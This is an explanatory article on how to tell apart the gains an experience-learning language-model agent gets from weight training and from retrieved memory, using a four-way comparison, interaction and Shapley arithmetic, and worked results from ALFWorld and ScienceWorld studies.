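# Telling training gains from memory gains when testing agents that learn from experience

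## How agents reuse experience, and where a gain can come from

A language-model agent is a language model that acts in several steps in an environment, such as a website, a code repository or a text game. The software around the model, called its harness, supplies the prompts and tools and runs the loop in which the model reads an observation, writes reasoning and picks an action. An agent that has worked through many tasks leaves a record of what succeeded and what failed. Developers can train the model on this record, which changes its weights, the learned numbers that determine what text it produces. Or they can leave the weights unchanged and put notes or examples from past attempts in the prompt, the text the model reads before it acts.

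Many published systems both train the model and give it notes from past experience, but report only one score. If the score rises, the training may have helped, the notes may have helped, or the notes may have helped only because the training taught the model to use them. Readers can't tell which from the score alone. The source of the gain affects what the system costs to run, how its operators can correct it, and what they lose when they replace the model.

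### A failed attempt in ALFWorld

ALFWorld is a text game in which an agent does household chores by typing commands. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) shows one agent's attempt to examine a mug with a desklamp. The agent searches the drawers, then goes to desk 1, where the objects listed include a mug and a desklamp. It picks up the mug, but then writes that it needs to find a desklamp and walks to desk 2, which has none. There it writes that it has found the lamp and twice types the command to use it. Nothing happens, and the attempt fails.

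A trajectory is the full record of such an attempt, including its observations, reasoning, actions and outcome. After the failure, a language model reads the trajectory and writes a reflection on what went wrong and what to do next time. Here the model writes that the agent should have looked for the lamp before the mug, that the lamp was on desk 1, and that the agent should go there next time. On the second attempt, the agent goes straight to desk 1, takes the mug, turns on the lamp and succeeds.

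The lamp's location is a fact about this one room. The advice to look for the lamp first could apply to other rooms, but it probably did not help even here, because the agent again picked up the mug first in the successful attempt.

Some researchers keep the model's weights frozen and give the agent a memory of trajectories and reflections like these. Others train the model on them and then test it without a memory. A third group trains the model and also keeps the memory attached.

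### Frozen weights with memory

Reflexion is an early example of a frozen model with a memory. The harness adds each reflection to the prompt for the next try at the same task and, in ALFWorld, keeps the last three. With GPT-3 as the model, the agent finished 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks, but it could retry each one, and retrying helps even without reflections. When *VRL-Bench* (2026) revisited Reflexion's settings, an agent that never saw a reflection improved from 36% to 50% by trying again.

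*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) carried lessons from one task to another. The agent first practises on training tasks, using Reflexion's retries. A model then compares failed and successful trajectories and edits a list of general insights by adding, rewording, upvoting or downvoting them. Each new insight starts with a vote count of two, and the harness drops it if the count reaches zero. At test time, the agent gets one try at each unseen task. Its prompt contains the whole list of insights and the successful trajectories from the most similar practice tasks.

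The harness finds those trajectories by retrieval. It turns the task description into a vector of numbers, compares it with the vectors of the stored items, and copies the closest items into the prompt. The store is called a memory bank. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent memory, sorts memory banks by how much a trajectory is processed before it is stored. Some keep the trajectory nearly whole, some keep a reflection on it, and some keep rules drawn from many trajectories.

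*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent system that works on websites and code repositories. After each task, a model judges whether the attempt succeeded, without seeing the right answer, and writes short lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the lesson itself. The harness retrieves relevant lessons for the next task and adds them to the system instruction, the standing part of the prompt. On WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 40.5% of tasks without memory and 48.8% with it. The model's weights did not change, so training cannot explain the difference.

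### Training, then testing without memory

Developers can instead use the mug task to change the model's weights. The simplest way is supervised fine-tuning. Developers pair an input with a target text and adjust the weights to make the model more likely to write the target, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The successful retry is a better target than the failed attempt, which would teach the model to type commands at a missing lamp.

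Reinforcement learning needs no target text. The model tries a task several times, the environment gives each try a reward, and the update makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the better tries. In GRPO, a common version, each try counts in proportion to its advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of try $i$, $\bar r$ is the average over all tries at that task, and $\sigma_r$ is their standard deviation (a small added constant prevents division by zero). If every try fails, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. As Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, point out, the rewards then give the model nothing to learn from, even if the failed trajectories are full of useful evidence.

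Reflection offers a way to use that evidence. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, have the model attempt a task, reflect on the feedback, and try again with the reflection in its prompt. Reinforcement learning acts on all three texts. A supervised step then trains the model on the successful retries, with the reflection taken out of the input:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,:\,s_i > 0} \log p_\theta(z_i \mid x_i).$$

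Here $x_i$ is a task, $z_i$ is the retry at it, and $s_i$ is the reward for that retry. The sum includes only those of the $N$ retries that earned a reward. $p_\theta(z_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ assigns to the retry when given only the task. Training thus teaches the model to produce, from the task alone, a retry that it originally wrote with help. On the puzzle game Sokoban, Qwen3-4B reached a final reward of 0.87 under this procedure, compared with 0.06 under ordinary reinforcement learning.

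The supervised step is a form of context distillation, which trains a model to behave without some context as it did with that context. *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to papers from 2021 and 2022, and describes it as matching a student that acts without the experience to a teacher that has the experience in its prompt. The teacher and student can be the same model. *R$^3$L* (2026) uses context distillation for agents by rolling the environment back to the step where an attempt went wrong, guiding the model from there, and storing the successful result without the guidance.

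The content of the missing context matters. In the mug task, the agent walked straight to desk 1 because the reflection gave the location. If the reflection is removed and the model is trained on the walk, it learns to head for desk 1 with no stated reason, which would only be a guess in any other room. Chen and colleagues found a similar problem with web-search agents over repeated rounds of distillation. Notes full of task-specific detail raised scores in the first round, but performance then fell below the untrained model's. The gains from notes that held general principles lasted better.

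Light and colleagues have an agent attempt a coding task and write a reflection, then fine-tune it with a loss that covers only the reflection's tokens, not the actions. After 20 updates, Qwen3.5-4B went from 44.2% to 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. Stored reflections cannot explain this gain, because the prompt holds none at test time and the harness adds no reflection step. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) trains on expert actions combined with the model's own written reflections. On ALFWorld, one model trained this way scored 85.9%, against 78.1% from imitating the expert alone.

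Any of these updates can change all the weights or only a few. With LoRA, developers train a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and leave the original model unchanged. *Re-ReST* (2024) used LoRA on Llama 2 7B, and training on the agent's own trajectories raised the agent's success rate in unseen ALFWorld rooms from 8.9% to 37.3%.

Agents can also use notes only during training. *PATS* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) puts notes in the prompt while the model practises, adds detail when the model keeps failing, trims them as it improves, and removes them before deployment. An agent trained this way has used a memory bank, but its test score without the bank reflects only its weights.

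### Training and retrieval together

Other developers keep the bank after training. SkillRL, which the PATS experiments include for comparison, trains a model by reinforcement learning with retrieved skills in its prompt and still retrieves them at test time. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it solved 91.4% of ALFWorld tasks. When Shi, Ma and colleagues ran it without the skills, it solved 84.8%. Both figures are needed to see how much the trained model's result depended on the prompt, and neither shows how the skills would have affected the untrained model.

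Rubrics can also influence an agent through both training and the prompt. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good result; for the mug task, it might require that the agent hold the mug when it turns on the lamp. Developers can show the rubric to the agent as guidance or use it to compute the reward in training. Rubric-scaffolded reinforcement learning, a method from 2025, does both. If the developers also leave the rubric in the prompt at test time, the score may improve because the model has learned to meet the criteria or because it can read them in the prompt.

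### Training that makes the agent write more

A fourth source of gain, which is easy to miss, is that a model may write more at test time after training, through longer reasoning, more tool calls or unprompted reflection. This change is in the weights, so a test without memory will correctly show it as an effect of training. But the change improves results by using extra tokens, much as a longer prompt or a second attempt would.

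Learning from experience can greatly increase the number of turns an agent takes. In the web-search experiments of Chen and colleagues, the base model averaged 2.5 turns per task, or 4.5 with experience in its prompt. After one weight update by context distillation on its own trajectories, it averaged 21.9 turns with no experience in the prompt. The updated agent took almost nine times as many turns as the base model, so comparing their scores also means comparing very different amounts of work.

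Some methods train agents to reflect without being prompted. In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) inject tool failures into practice tasks, restore the environment to just before the agent's first mistake, and let the model continue with a written recovery rule in its prompt. They keep the continuations that solve the task and remove the rule from the training input. The trained agent should then notice a bad tool result and change its plan by itself. Its prompt contains no memory, but part of any improvement probably comes from the diagnosis it now writes for itself.

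When a trained model writes more and scores higher, the extra text may not explain the gain. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models on worked mathematics problems, using training sets of equal size that differed in how long the reasoning continued after it first reached an answer. The models trained on the longest continuations wrote more and scored 4.05 percentage points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the difference, and the reasoning after them for only 0.3. The split may differ for agents, because an agent can get new information from its environment when it reconsiders an answer, while a model rechecking a mathematics problem cannot.

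Training can also shorten the output. When Light and colleagues asked for reflections on how the agent could have solved a task more directly, later attempts used 11.7% fewer tokens than under their standard reflection prompt. An evaluator has to measure output length, because it can't be inferred from the method's name whether outputs became longer or shorter.

### Why the source of a gain matters

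Memory uses extra tokens on every task. In the ALFWorld comparison above, SkillRL used an average of 29,933 tokens with its skills in the prompt and 11,908 without them. That is two and a half times as many tokens for a gain of less than seven points in success rate. Good notes can offset some of this by reducing the number of steps a task takes. Gemini 2.5 Flash needed 8.3 steps per WebArena task with ReasoningBank, compared with 9.7 without it. A trained model without memory needs no lookup, although it may use tokens on the longer reasoning it has learned to write.

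A memory bank takes up tokens, but operators can read it, correct a wrong rule, or delete an entry when a user asks them to. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, lists support for deletion requests among the design objectives of agent memory, and also warns that one bad entry can pollute the store for many steps, though an operator can find and remove that entry. ExpeL needs no access to the weights, so it works with closed models. An operator can also attach an existing bank to a newer model, whereas an adapter trained for one model will not generally fit another. The operator would have to test whether the new model benefits as much from the notes.

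Weights are harder to inspect than a bank of notes. Chen and colleagues found that after three rounds of one kind of distillation, their agent answered without searching in 63.82% of cases. They attributed this to giving the teacher the same notes at every step, not to the form of the notes, so an auditor who read the bank would have had little reason to expect the failure. Changes to the weights are also hard to undo selectively. Removing a LoRA adapter restores the original model, but it removes the adapter's good lessons along with the bad one.

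An operator choosing between a training run and a memory bank therefore needs to know what the agent would score if only the weights, or only the prompt, had changed, which a combined score does not show.

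## The four-way comparison and its arithmetic

To find out where a gain came from, an evaluator can test the agent with its original weights and with its trained weights, each with and without memory. All four tests use the same harness, step limit, number of attempts and held-out tasks, which appear in neither the training data nor the memory bank. The design needs only one training run, because both tests of the trained agent use the same weights.

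Let $S(w,m)$ be the success rate, where $w$ is 0 for the original weights and 1 for the trained ones, and $m$ is 0 without memory and 1 with it. The training gain is the change from training alone, and the memory gain is the change from memory alone:

$$T = S(1,0) - S(0,0), \qquad M = S(0,1) - S(0,0).$$

If the two gains simply added up, an agent with both would score $S(0,0) + T + M$. The interaction is the difference between its actual score and that sum:

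$$I = S(1,1) - S(1,0) - S(0,1) + S(0,0).$$

The same four terms can be grouped as $[S(1,1) - S(1,0)] - [S(0,1) - S(0,0)]$, the memory gain in the trained model minus the memory gain in the untrained one. If this interaction is positive, memory helps more after training, perhaps because the model has learned to use its notes. If it is negative, memory helps less after training, perhaps because the notes repeat what the model has already learned.

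### Why two scores are not enough

Many reports compare only the finished system with the untrained agent without memory. In the notation above, that difference is

$$S(1,1) - S(0,0) = T + M + I,$$

which is one equation with three unknowns. If an agent improves from 20% to 60%, all 40 points could be interaction, with neither source doing anything alone, or training could have cost ten points while memory added fifty.

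*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) explains that testing one component at a time is the least expensive design, but it cannot separate the components' own effects from their interactions. If two components help only in combination, adding either one alone shows no improvement. That project had four components, which gave 16 possible combinations, and its researchers began with a carefully chosen eight. With only training and memory, there are four combinations, and running all of them is usually affordable.

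The four tests also have to differ only in the weights and the memory. *PFAgent* (2026), which describes an agent for analysing electricity grids, plans the right four: the base model, a fine-tuned version, the base model with retrieval, and both together. But its retrieval mode also adds a gate on the code the agent generates, so a gain in that mode could come from the gate. *PFAgent* also calls the combined mode the upper bound, but the tests should establish whether it scores highest.

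A similar problem can affect the baseline. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) tests every combination of three tools for an agent that translates mathematics into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. For the combination with no tools, it reuses a one-shot baseline, on the grounds that an agent loop without tools is equivalent. This would be risky in a test of memory, because the loop alone may improve results, and that improvement would be counted as a gain from memory or training. One of the three tools is a fine-tuned translation model, but the model is separate from the agent, so comparing results with and without it does not measure the effect of changing the agent's own weights.

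### The NAVER Labs study

*Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues, 2026), from NAVER Labs Europe, gives the clearest worked example. The paper tests agents on ALFWorld and on ScienceWorld, a text environment of school science experiments. Its memory method, ExpRAG (experience retrieval-augmented generation), uses a bank of whole trajectories, including failures, from a scripted expert, which is a rule-following program supplied with the environment. Before the agent's first move, the harness finds the two stored tasks whose descriptions are closest to the new one and copies their trajectories into the system prompt, labelled as successful or unsuccessful. The memory is frozen, so the agent cannot add to it during the test.

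The researchers divided ALFWorld's six task types into two groups. In the easy tasks, the agent examines an object under a light, cleans an object and puts it away, or moves an object. In the hard tasks, it heats something, cools something, or places two objects. They trained LoRA adapters only on successful easy-task trajectories, for nine passes through the data, and tested them on 73 new easy tasks and 61 hard ones. This split leaves room for memory to improve scores, whereas on ALFWorld's official test set, which mixes all six types, a LoRA adapter had already brought one model to 94.1%, above the scripted expert's 89.6%.

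For Ministral 3-8B on the hard tasks, the success rate was 0.0% with neither training nor memory, 47.5% with memory only, 34.4% with training only, and 67.2% with both. Ferraz and colleagues do not calculate the interaction, but it follows from these scores:

$$I = 67.2 - 34.4 - 47.5 + 0.0 = -14.7.$$

Training and memory each raised the overall score, and using both beat using either alone, but the combined gain was smaller than the sum of the separate gains. On easy tasks, the agent scored 8.2% with neither, 54.8% with memory alone, 98.6% with training alone and 97.3% with both. Memory added 46.6 points before training and nothing after it, since the 1.3-point drop reflects a single task. The interaction on easy tasks, which is memory's effect after training minus its effect before, is −47.9 points.

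The table gives the scores for all four models, with the interactions calculated in the same way.

| Model | Tasks | Neither | Memory only | Training only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3-8B | hard | 0.0 | 47.5 | 34.4 | 67.2 | −14.7 |
| Gemma 3-4B | hard | 0.0 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 3.3 | −3.2 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | hard | 23.0 | 81.9 or 68.9 | 21.3 | 70.5 | −9.7 or +3.3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B-1M | hard | 3.3 | 54.1 | 23.0 | 68.9 | −4.9 |
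| Ministral 3-8B | easy | 8.2 | 54.8 | 98.6 | 97.3 | −47.9 |
| Gemma 3-4B | easy | 1.4 | 20.6 | 61.6 | 57.5 | −23.3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | easy | 35.6 | 81.6 | 86.3 | 89.0 | −43.3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B-1M | easy | 6.9 | 67.1 | 98.6 | 82.2 | −76.6 |

These interactions are less precise than they look. The scores with neither training nor memory come from separate tables, while the other scores come from the main fine-tuning experiment. Ministral's scores with neither are also averages over three seeds, which varied details such as where objects lay in the room. When Ferraz and colleagues ran all the hard-task conditions for Ministral on the same three seeds, they got 0.0%, 44.3%, 31.1% and 68.3%. Those scores give an interaction of −7.1, half the original figure.

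The original difference of −14.7 points between the memory gains before and after training amounts to nine of the 61 tasks. The study's 95% interval for the memory gain runs from 34.4 to 60.7 points before training and from 18.0 to 47.5 after it. These intervals overlap, and the researchers give no interval for the difference between the two gains. Measuring that difference, known as the interaction, takes more test tasks than measuring either gain.

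For Qwen 2.5-7B, even the sign of the interaction is uncertain, because the study gives two scores for memory only. The interaction is −9.7 with the 81.9% in one table and +3.3 with the 68.9% in another. The scores match two runs, one with a bank of easy and hard tasks and one with hard tasks alone. The researchers also suspect that this model had already been exposed to ALFWorld, since it solved 29.9% of all tasks untrained, while the closely related 1M version solved 5.2%. If so, its baseline already includes some of the benefit of training on ALFWorld.

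The memory gain and the training gain on hard tasks also come from different experience. The memory bank for those tests held 1,805 trajectories from hard task types, while the adapter had learned only from easy task types. The result therefore does not show that putting lessons in the prompt works better than training the same lessons into the weights.

### Dividing the credit

When training and memory interact, the credit each gets depends on which one the evaluator adds first. In Ministral's original hard-task results, adding training first credits it with 34.4 points and leaves 32.8 for memory, while adding memory first credits it with 47.5 points and leaves 19.7 for training. Both splits total 67.2 points, and the data provide no basis for choosing between them.

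A common compromise is to average the two orders:

$$\phi_T = \frac{34.4 + 19.7}{2} = 27.05, \qquad \phi_M = \frac{47.5 + 32.8}{2} = 40.15.$$

These are Shapley values, which come from the theory of how players in a cooperative game might share a joint payoff. *AgentSHAP* (2025), which uses them to measure the importance of an agent's tools, lists the four conditions that only they satisfy: the shares add up to the total; players with equal contributions get equal shares; a player that never changes the result gets nothing; and if the payoffs of two games are added together, so are the shares. For training and memory, the formula reduces to $\phi_T = T + I/2$ and $\phi_M = M + I/2$. It splits the interaction in half because the second condition requires it, and no measurement of the agent supports that split over any other. The Shapley split is a convention for sharing credit and adds no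 information to the four scores.

The Shapley split can mislead an operator who is deciding whether to keep the memory bank. On easy tasks, it credits memory with 22.65 points of Ministral's improvement, yet removing memory from the trained agent would not lower its score. The operator needs $S(1,1) - S(1,0)$, the difference memory makes to the trained agent's score.

Shapley values can also shift with the rest of the system. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) reports that the values changed when a different model replaced the default one, against which the other models were compared. The ranking of the test models was more stable for reasoning, where 91.67% of pairs kept their order, than for reflection, where only 58.33% did.

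With more components, the average covers more situations and can hide larger differences. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of planning, tools, memory (notes the agent keeps within a single task), structured reasoning and reflection. With Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, memory had a Shapley value, or average contribution, of +0.015. Adding memory to tools and reflection raised accuracy from 0.33 to 0.38, but adding it to tools, reflection and structured reasoning lowered accuracy from 0.43 to 0.42. The average matches neither change, though each test had only 100 questions, so these differences may be noise.

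### Floors and ceilings

A success rate cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%, and these limits alone can create an interaction. Trained Ministral solved 98.6% of easy tasks without memory, so memory could add at most 1.4 points, compared with the 46.6 points it added to the untrained model. However useful the notes were, the interaction could not have been higher than $1.4 - 46.6 = -45.2$. The measured value was −47.9. Almost all of it comes from the ceiling, so it is very little evidence of whether training and memory taught the agent the same things.

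At the other end of the scale, Gemma 3-4B scored between 0.0% and 4.9% in all four hard-task conditions. Its interaction of −3.2 percentage points is equivalent to only two tasks. A score of zero also doesn't show how close the agent came to succeeding. Training might bring an agent from far off to nearly succeeding without changing its score, and a small hint from memory could then produce a large gain.

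Even away from these limits, the size of an interaction depends on what the evaluator expects two independent sources to do. The formula for $I$ expects their gains to add up, so Ministral should have solved 81.9% of hard tasks. But some tasks that memory makes solvable will be tasks that training has made solvable too, and the agent can only solve them once. If training and memory each made a task solvable independently of the other, the agent would fail only when both failed to help, and its expected success rate would be

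$$1 - (1 - 0.344)(1 - 0.475) = 0.656.$$

The actual 67.2% is 14.7 points lower than expected if the gains should add up, and 1.6 points higher than expected if they should overlap by chance. "The two sources interfere with each other" would be a poor summary of either calculation.

Changing the scale cannot remove an interaction in which memory helps one model and hurts the other. On easy tasks, memory raised untrained Qwen 2.5-7B-1M from 6.9% to 67.1% but lowered the trained version from 98.6% to 82.2%. A ceiling could explain the lack of a gain in the trained version, but not a 16-point loss. The adapter's training prompts contained no retrieved trajectories, so the longer prompt may have disrupted what it had learned.

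Differences can also disappear well below 100%. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, Liu found that adding reflection to tool use lowered the 8-billion-parameter Llama's score by 0.040 and raised the 70-billion-parameter model's by 0.072. But Claude Haiku 4.5 scored between 0.395 and 0.398 out of 1 in every combination Liu reports for it. Something other than the components was limiting that model, and an evaluator who saw only its scores might conclude that memory never matters. In a better test set, all four scores fall in the middle of the range. If that is impossible, the evaluator can report easy and hard tasks separately, as the NAVER Labs study does.

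### Training with retrieved trajectories in the prompt

The adapters described so far were trained on trajectories alone and were given retrieved examples only at test time. Ferraz and colleagues also trained a version called ExpRAG-LoRA on the same easy tasks, with two retrieved trajectories in each training prompt, chosen the same way as at test time. With memory attached, it solved 88.5% of the hard tasks, compared with 67.2% for the plain adapter.

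The adapter trained with examples in its prompt is a third set of weights, $w = R$, and it needs its own test without memory, $S(R,0)$. A model that has always trained this way may have learned to solve the tasks, or only to follow the examples, so the plain adapter's no-memory score of 34.4% can't replace that test. Comparing that score with the 88.5% that $R$ reaches with memory would change both the training and the prompt, which the design is meant to avoid. With memory attached in both cases, the difference due to the training method is $S(R,1) - S(1,1) = 21.3$ points, with an interval from 9.8 to 34.4.

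In the three-seed results, both adapters did about equally well without memory: 31.1% for the plain adapter and 30.6% for ExpRAG-LoRA. With memory they reached 68.3% and 91.8%. ExpRAG-LoRA's interaction is therefore

$$91.8 - 30.6 - 44.3 + 0.0 = +16.9,$$

where the plain adapter's is −7.1. Training with retrieved examples made the agent no better at hard tasks by itself, but much better at using examples of them. Gemma 3-4B shows the pattern most sharply. It solved 4.9% of hard ALFWorld tasks with memory only, 4.9% after ExpRAG-LoRA training with an empty bank, and 73.8% with both.

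On ScienceWorld's hard tasks, testing only without memory would have made ExpRAG-LoRA training look harmful. Without memory, Ministral scored 4.7% untrained, 3.1% after ExpRAG-LoRA training, and 14.6% with the plain adapter. With memory, ExpRAG-LoRA scored highest at 47.9%, compared with 31.2% for the plain adapter and 20.3% for the untrained model.

The researchers then changed the bank's contents while keeping each model's weights fixed. The "mismatched" bank held only easy-task trajectories, although the test tasks were hard. The "self-generated" bank held a previous failed attempt at each test task. The table shows the three-seed results for Ministral on ALFWorld's hard tasks.

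| Contents of the bank | Untrained | Plain LoRA | ExpRAG-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert trajectories of hard tasks | 44.3 | 68.3 | 91.8 |
| Expert trajectories of easy tasks (mismatched) | 8.7 | 29.5 | 41.5 |
| Failed attempts at the test tasks (self-generated) | 0.0 | 31.1 | 60.7 |
| Nothing (empty) | 0.0 | 31.1 | 30.6 |

ExpRAG-LoRA did better with the wrong kind of example than with none. Ferraz and colleagues explain that an empty bank gives the model a prompt unlike any it saw in training, while a mismatched bank keeps the prompt familiar and may still hold useful partial steps. The 30.6% score with an empty bank may therefore understate what the weights have learned. The model needed few examples of the right kind, and still solved 83.6% of tasks with only 15 expert trajectories of hard tasks instead of 1,805.

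The self-generated bank doubled ExpRAG-LoRA's score even though it contained no successes. But its trajectories recorded attempts at the test tasks themselves, so they could show where objects were, much as the reflection in the mug task gave the location of the desklamp. The agent was trying a known room a second time, so the result does not show that it had learned a general lesson from failure. The stored attempts apparently came from the untrained model, since they all failed and both adapters solve about 30% of these tasks with an empty bank. On ScienceWorld the benefit almost vanished, with ExpRAG-LoRA rising from 3.1% to 4.7% and the plain adapter falling from 14.6% to 6.2%.

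### When training changes only the memory

In some systems, the acting model never trains. *Auto-Dreamer* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate model that periodically rewrites the agent's notes, merging duplicates and dropping errors. Without the notes, the agent is the same before and after this training, so $S(1,0)$ must equal $S(0,0)$ and the training gain is zero by design.

On ScienceWorld, the agent solved 28.7% of tasks without memory, 31.4% with notes rewritten by the untrained model, and 41.1% after that model was trained. The memory gain is therefore 2.7 points, and the interaction, the further gain from training the rewriting model, is 9.7. On ALFWorld the three scores were 30.8%, 59.2% and 60.2%, so nearly all of the improvement came before the rewriting model was trained. For a system of this kind, the informative comparison is between trained and untrained note-writing,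 with the agent given notes in both tests.

### What a missing score rules out

Reports often give only three of the four scores, which limits what a reader can conclude. *ENGRAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that both trains on stored experience and retrieves it. In matched ALFWorld tests, the full system scored 90.3%, memory with the original weights 82.1%, and the trained weights without retrieval 85.1%. The comparison omits the untrained agent without memory, so the gain from training alone or from memory alone can't be calculated. The interaction would be $90.3 - 85.1 - 82.1 + S(0,0)$, which is positive only if the missing score is above 76.9%. The full system's score also partly reflects a gate that decides when to use the trained weights, since success fell to 87.3% without it.

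The table sets out what each gap allows and rules out.

| Missing from the report | What a reader can still calculate | Claims the report cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| $S(1,0)$ and $S(0,1)$ | The total improvement | That training helped, that memory helped, or that they reinforce each other |
| $S(0,0)$ and $S(0,1)$, as in the SkillRL comparison | What memory adds to the trained agent | That training helped, or that memory would help the untrained model |
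| $S(0,0)$, as in the ALFWorld ablation by Yang and colleagues | What each source adds when the other is present | The size of either gain alone, or of the interaction |
| $S(1,0)$ | The memory gain, and what training adds when memory is attached | That the lessons are now in the weights, or that the operator can remove the bank |
| $S(0,1)$ | The training gain, and what memory adds after training | That the system needed training, since memory alone might have done as well |
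| $S(1,1)$ | Both gains | That the two work well together |
| $S(R,0)$, for a model trained with retrieved examples | What memory-assisted training adds when memory is attached | That the model learned the tasks, since it may have learned only to use the examples |

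## Testing the trained agent without its memory

The training gain, $S(1,0) - S(0,0)$, compares the original and trained weights, both without memory. To measure it, an evaluator switches off everything the harness carries over from earlier tasks and runs both sets of weights on the same test. Some of this carried-over material is easy to miss. In Experiential Reinforcement Learning, for example, Shi, Chen and colleagues have the model write each reflection as a new system prompt, so the agent would still have a memory if an evaluator emptied the memory bank but left the latest system prompt in place.

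### What to remove and what to keep

The test takes these steps, in order:

1. Choose held-out tasks, and save a complete prompt from a normal run with memory to see what has to go.
2. Detach the memory bank, and block both reading and writing.
3. Delete stored reflections, rubrics and lessons wherever the harness puts them, including the system prompt and any files the agent can open.
4. Delete worked examples taken from past attempts.
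5. Turn off any step in which the harness asks for a reflection, and any retry that follows it.
6. Keep the task instructions, observation format, tools, step limit and decoding settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. Keep the history of the current attempt too, because the agent needs it to know what it has just done.
7. Run both sets of weights, and check that they receive the same first prompt on every task.

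Any reflection that the trained model writes unprompted stays in the test.

PATS gives an agent notes during practice and withdraws them before deployment. Shi, Ma and colleagues test it with a good version of this protocol, which they call unsupported evaluation. All the notes sit in one block of the prompt, under headings for general principles, skills for the task type, and mistakes to avoid. For the test, the harness deletes the whole block and changes nothing else. The researchers tested the final checkpoint (the saved weights after 150 updates), so they could not pick the checkpoint that happened to score best. They ran three training seeds, with one attempt at each of 140 ALFWorld tasks and 500 tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop.

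With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the PATS agent solved 79.0% of ALFWorld tasks with its notes and 80.7% without them. SkillRL, which normally keeps its skills at test time, solved 71.9% with them and 47.4% without. Removing memory therefore widened PATS's lead from about 7 points to 33. Some of SkillRL's drop may come from the unfamiliar prompt, which probably also affected the NAVER Labs adapter when its bank was empty. A low score without memory is therefore weaker evidence about the weights when the agent has always trained with memory.

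A success rate also misses learning that is not yet enough to finish a task. In a smaller experiment, Shi, Ma and colleagues took 24 successful attempts that a model had made with notes. They measured how improbable a model found the text of those attempts with and without the notes:

$$\Delta = L_{\text{without notes}} - L_{\text{with notes}},$$

where $L$ is the average negative log-probability per token. A smaller gap means that the model depends less on the notes to produce the same text. After 50 updates of practice with notes, the gap had shrunk by 38.3%. The gap could also shrink because the model had become worse at using notes, so $L_{\text{without notes}}$ needs its own check. It was 0.601 for this model and 0.636 for one that had practised without notes, and lower is better.

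Without notes, the two models solved 23.0% and 17.7% of 16 held-out tasks, with standard deviations of six to eight points across seeds. Giving the notes back to the first model raised its score to 34.4%, so its weights had captured only part of the notes' benefit. The 24 attempts came from two game files, so this result demonstrates the measurement more than it supports a general conclusion.

The notes that help an agent most while they are in its prompt do not necessarily produce the best weights after training. A fixed library of 55 skills raised the success rate of a partly trained PATS agent at all five checkpoints tested. At update 10, the library raised the rate from 10.2% to 15.2%, while the notes PATS had written by then lowered it to 5.1%. But when tested without notes at the end of training, the agent that had started with the library succeeded 70.2% of the time, compared with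 80.7% for the agent that had started with an empty bank. The library run also had room for 80 entries instead of 30, so the starting notes were not the only difference.

### Four meanings of "zero-shot"

Papers often call a test like this "zero-shot", but the term has several meanings. Shi, Ma and colleagues use it for a prompt without worked examples. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* uses it for a model with no training on the task. Shi, Chen and colleagues use it for a test without reflections or feedback, although their agent has already trained on puzzles from the same generator. Elsewhere in machine learning, it often means testing a model on kinds of tasks it never trained on.

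A trained agent without notes can be zero-shot in one of these senses but not in another, and its score can depend on which sense applies. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Llama 3.1 8B trained with reflections scored 85.2% on ALFWorld and 72.7% on the benchmark's out-of-domain tasks. When trained only to imitate the expert, it scored 80.5% and 63.3%. Training with reflections therefore added 4.7 points on familiar kinds of task and 9.4 on unfamiliar ones. Instead of using "zero-shot", a clear report states whether the model was trained, whether the prompt held examples or memory, and how the test tasks relate to the training tasks.

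### A fair score for the untrained model

An untrained model can fail because it cannot do the task, or because it writes its actions in a format the harness rejects. Training fixes formatting errors quickly. If the baseline prompt leaves the format unclear, the gain from fixing those errors will look like an improvement in the model's ability to do the task.

Published baselines for the same model vary enough to change the estimated gain from training. Untrained Qwen2.5-7B solved 0.7% of ALFWorld tasks in the PATS experiments, 14.8% in *Agent Learning via Early Experience* and 29.9% in the NAVER Labs study. None of these figures is wrong, because the harnesses and test sets differ. An agent that reached 80% after training would have gained about 79, 65 or 50 points, depending on the baseline.

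In the PATS experiments, worked examples raised the number of ALFWorld tasks that untrained Qwen2.5-7B solved from 1 to 16 out of 140. Twelve of those 16 were among the test's 13 tasks that involve examining an object under a light. The model could evidently do those tasks without training, so an evaluator who saw only the zero-shot score would credit training with teaching them.

Developers usually adjust a harness until their trained agent works in it, and the untrained model needs the same effort. The evaluator can try an equal number of prompt wordings for each model on separate validation tasks, then fix the choice before the test. The prompt should explain the action format and the environment's rules. If the model needs an example to get the format right, both models should receive an invented one that shows the form of an action but not how to solve a task. If the two models do best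 with different prompts, the evaluator can test both models with both. Reporting how many actions the harness rejected also helps, since a score near zero does not show why the model failed.

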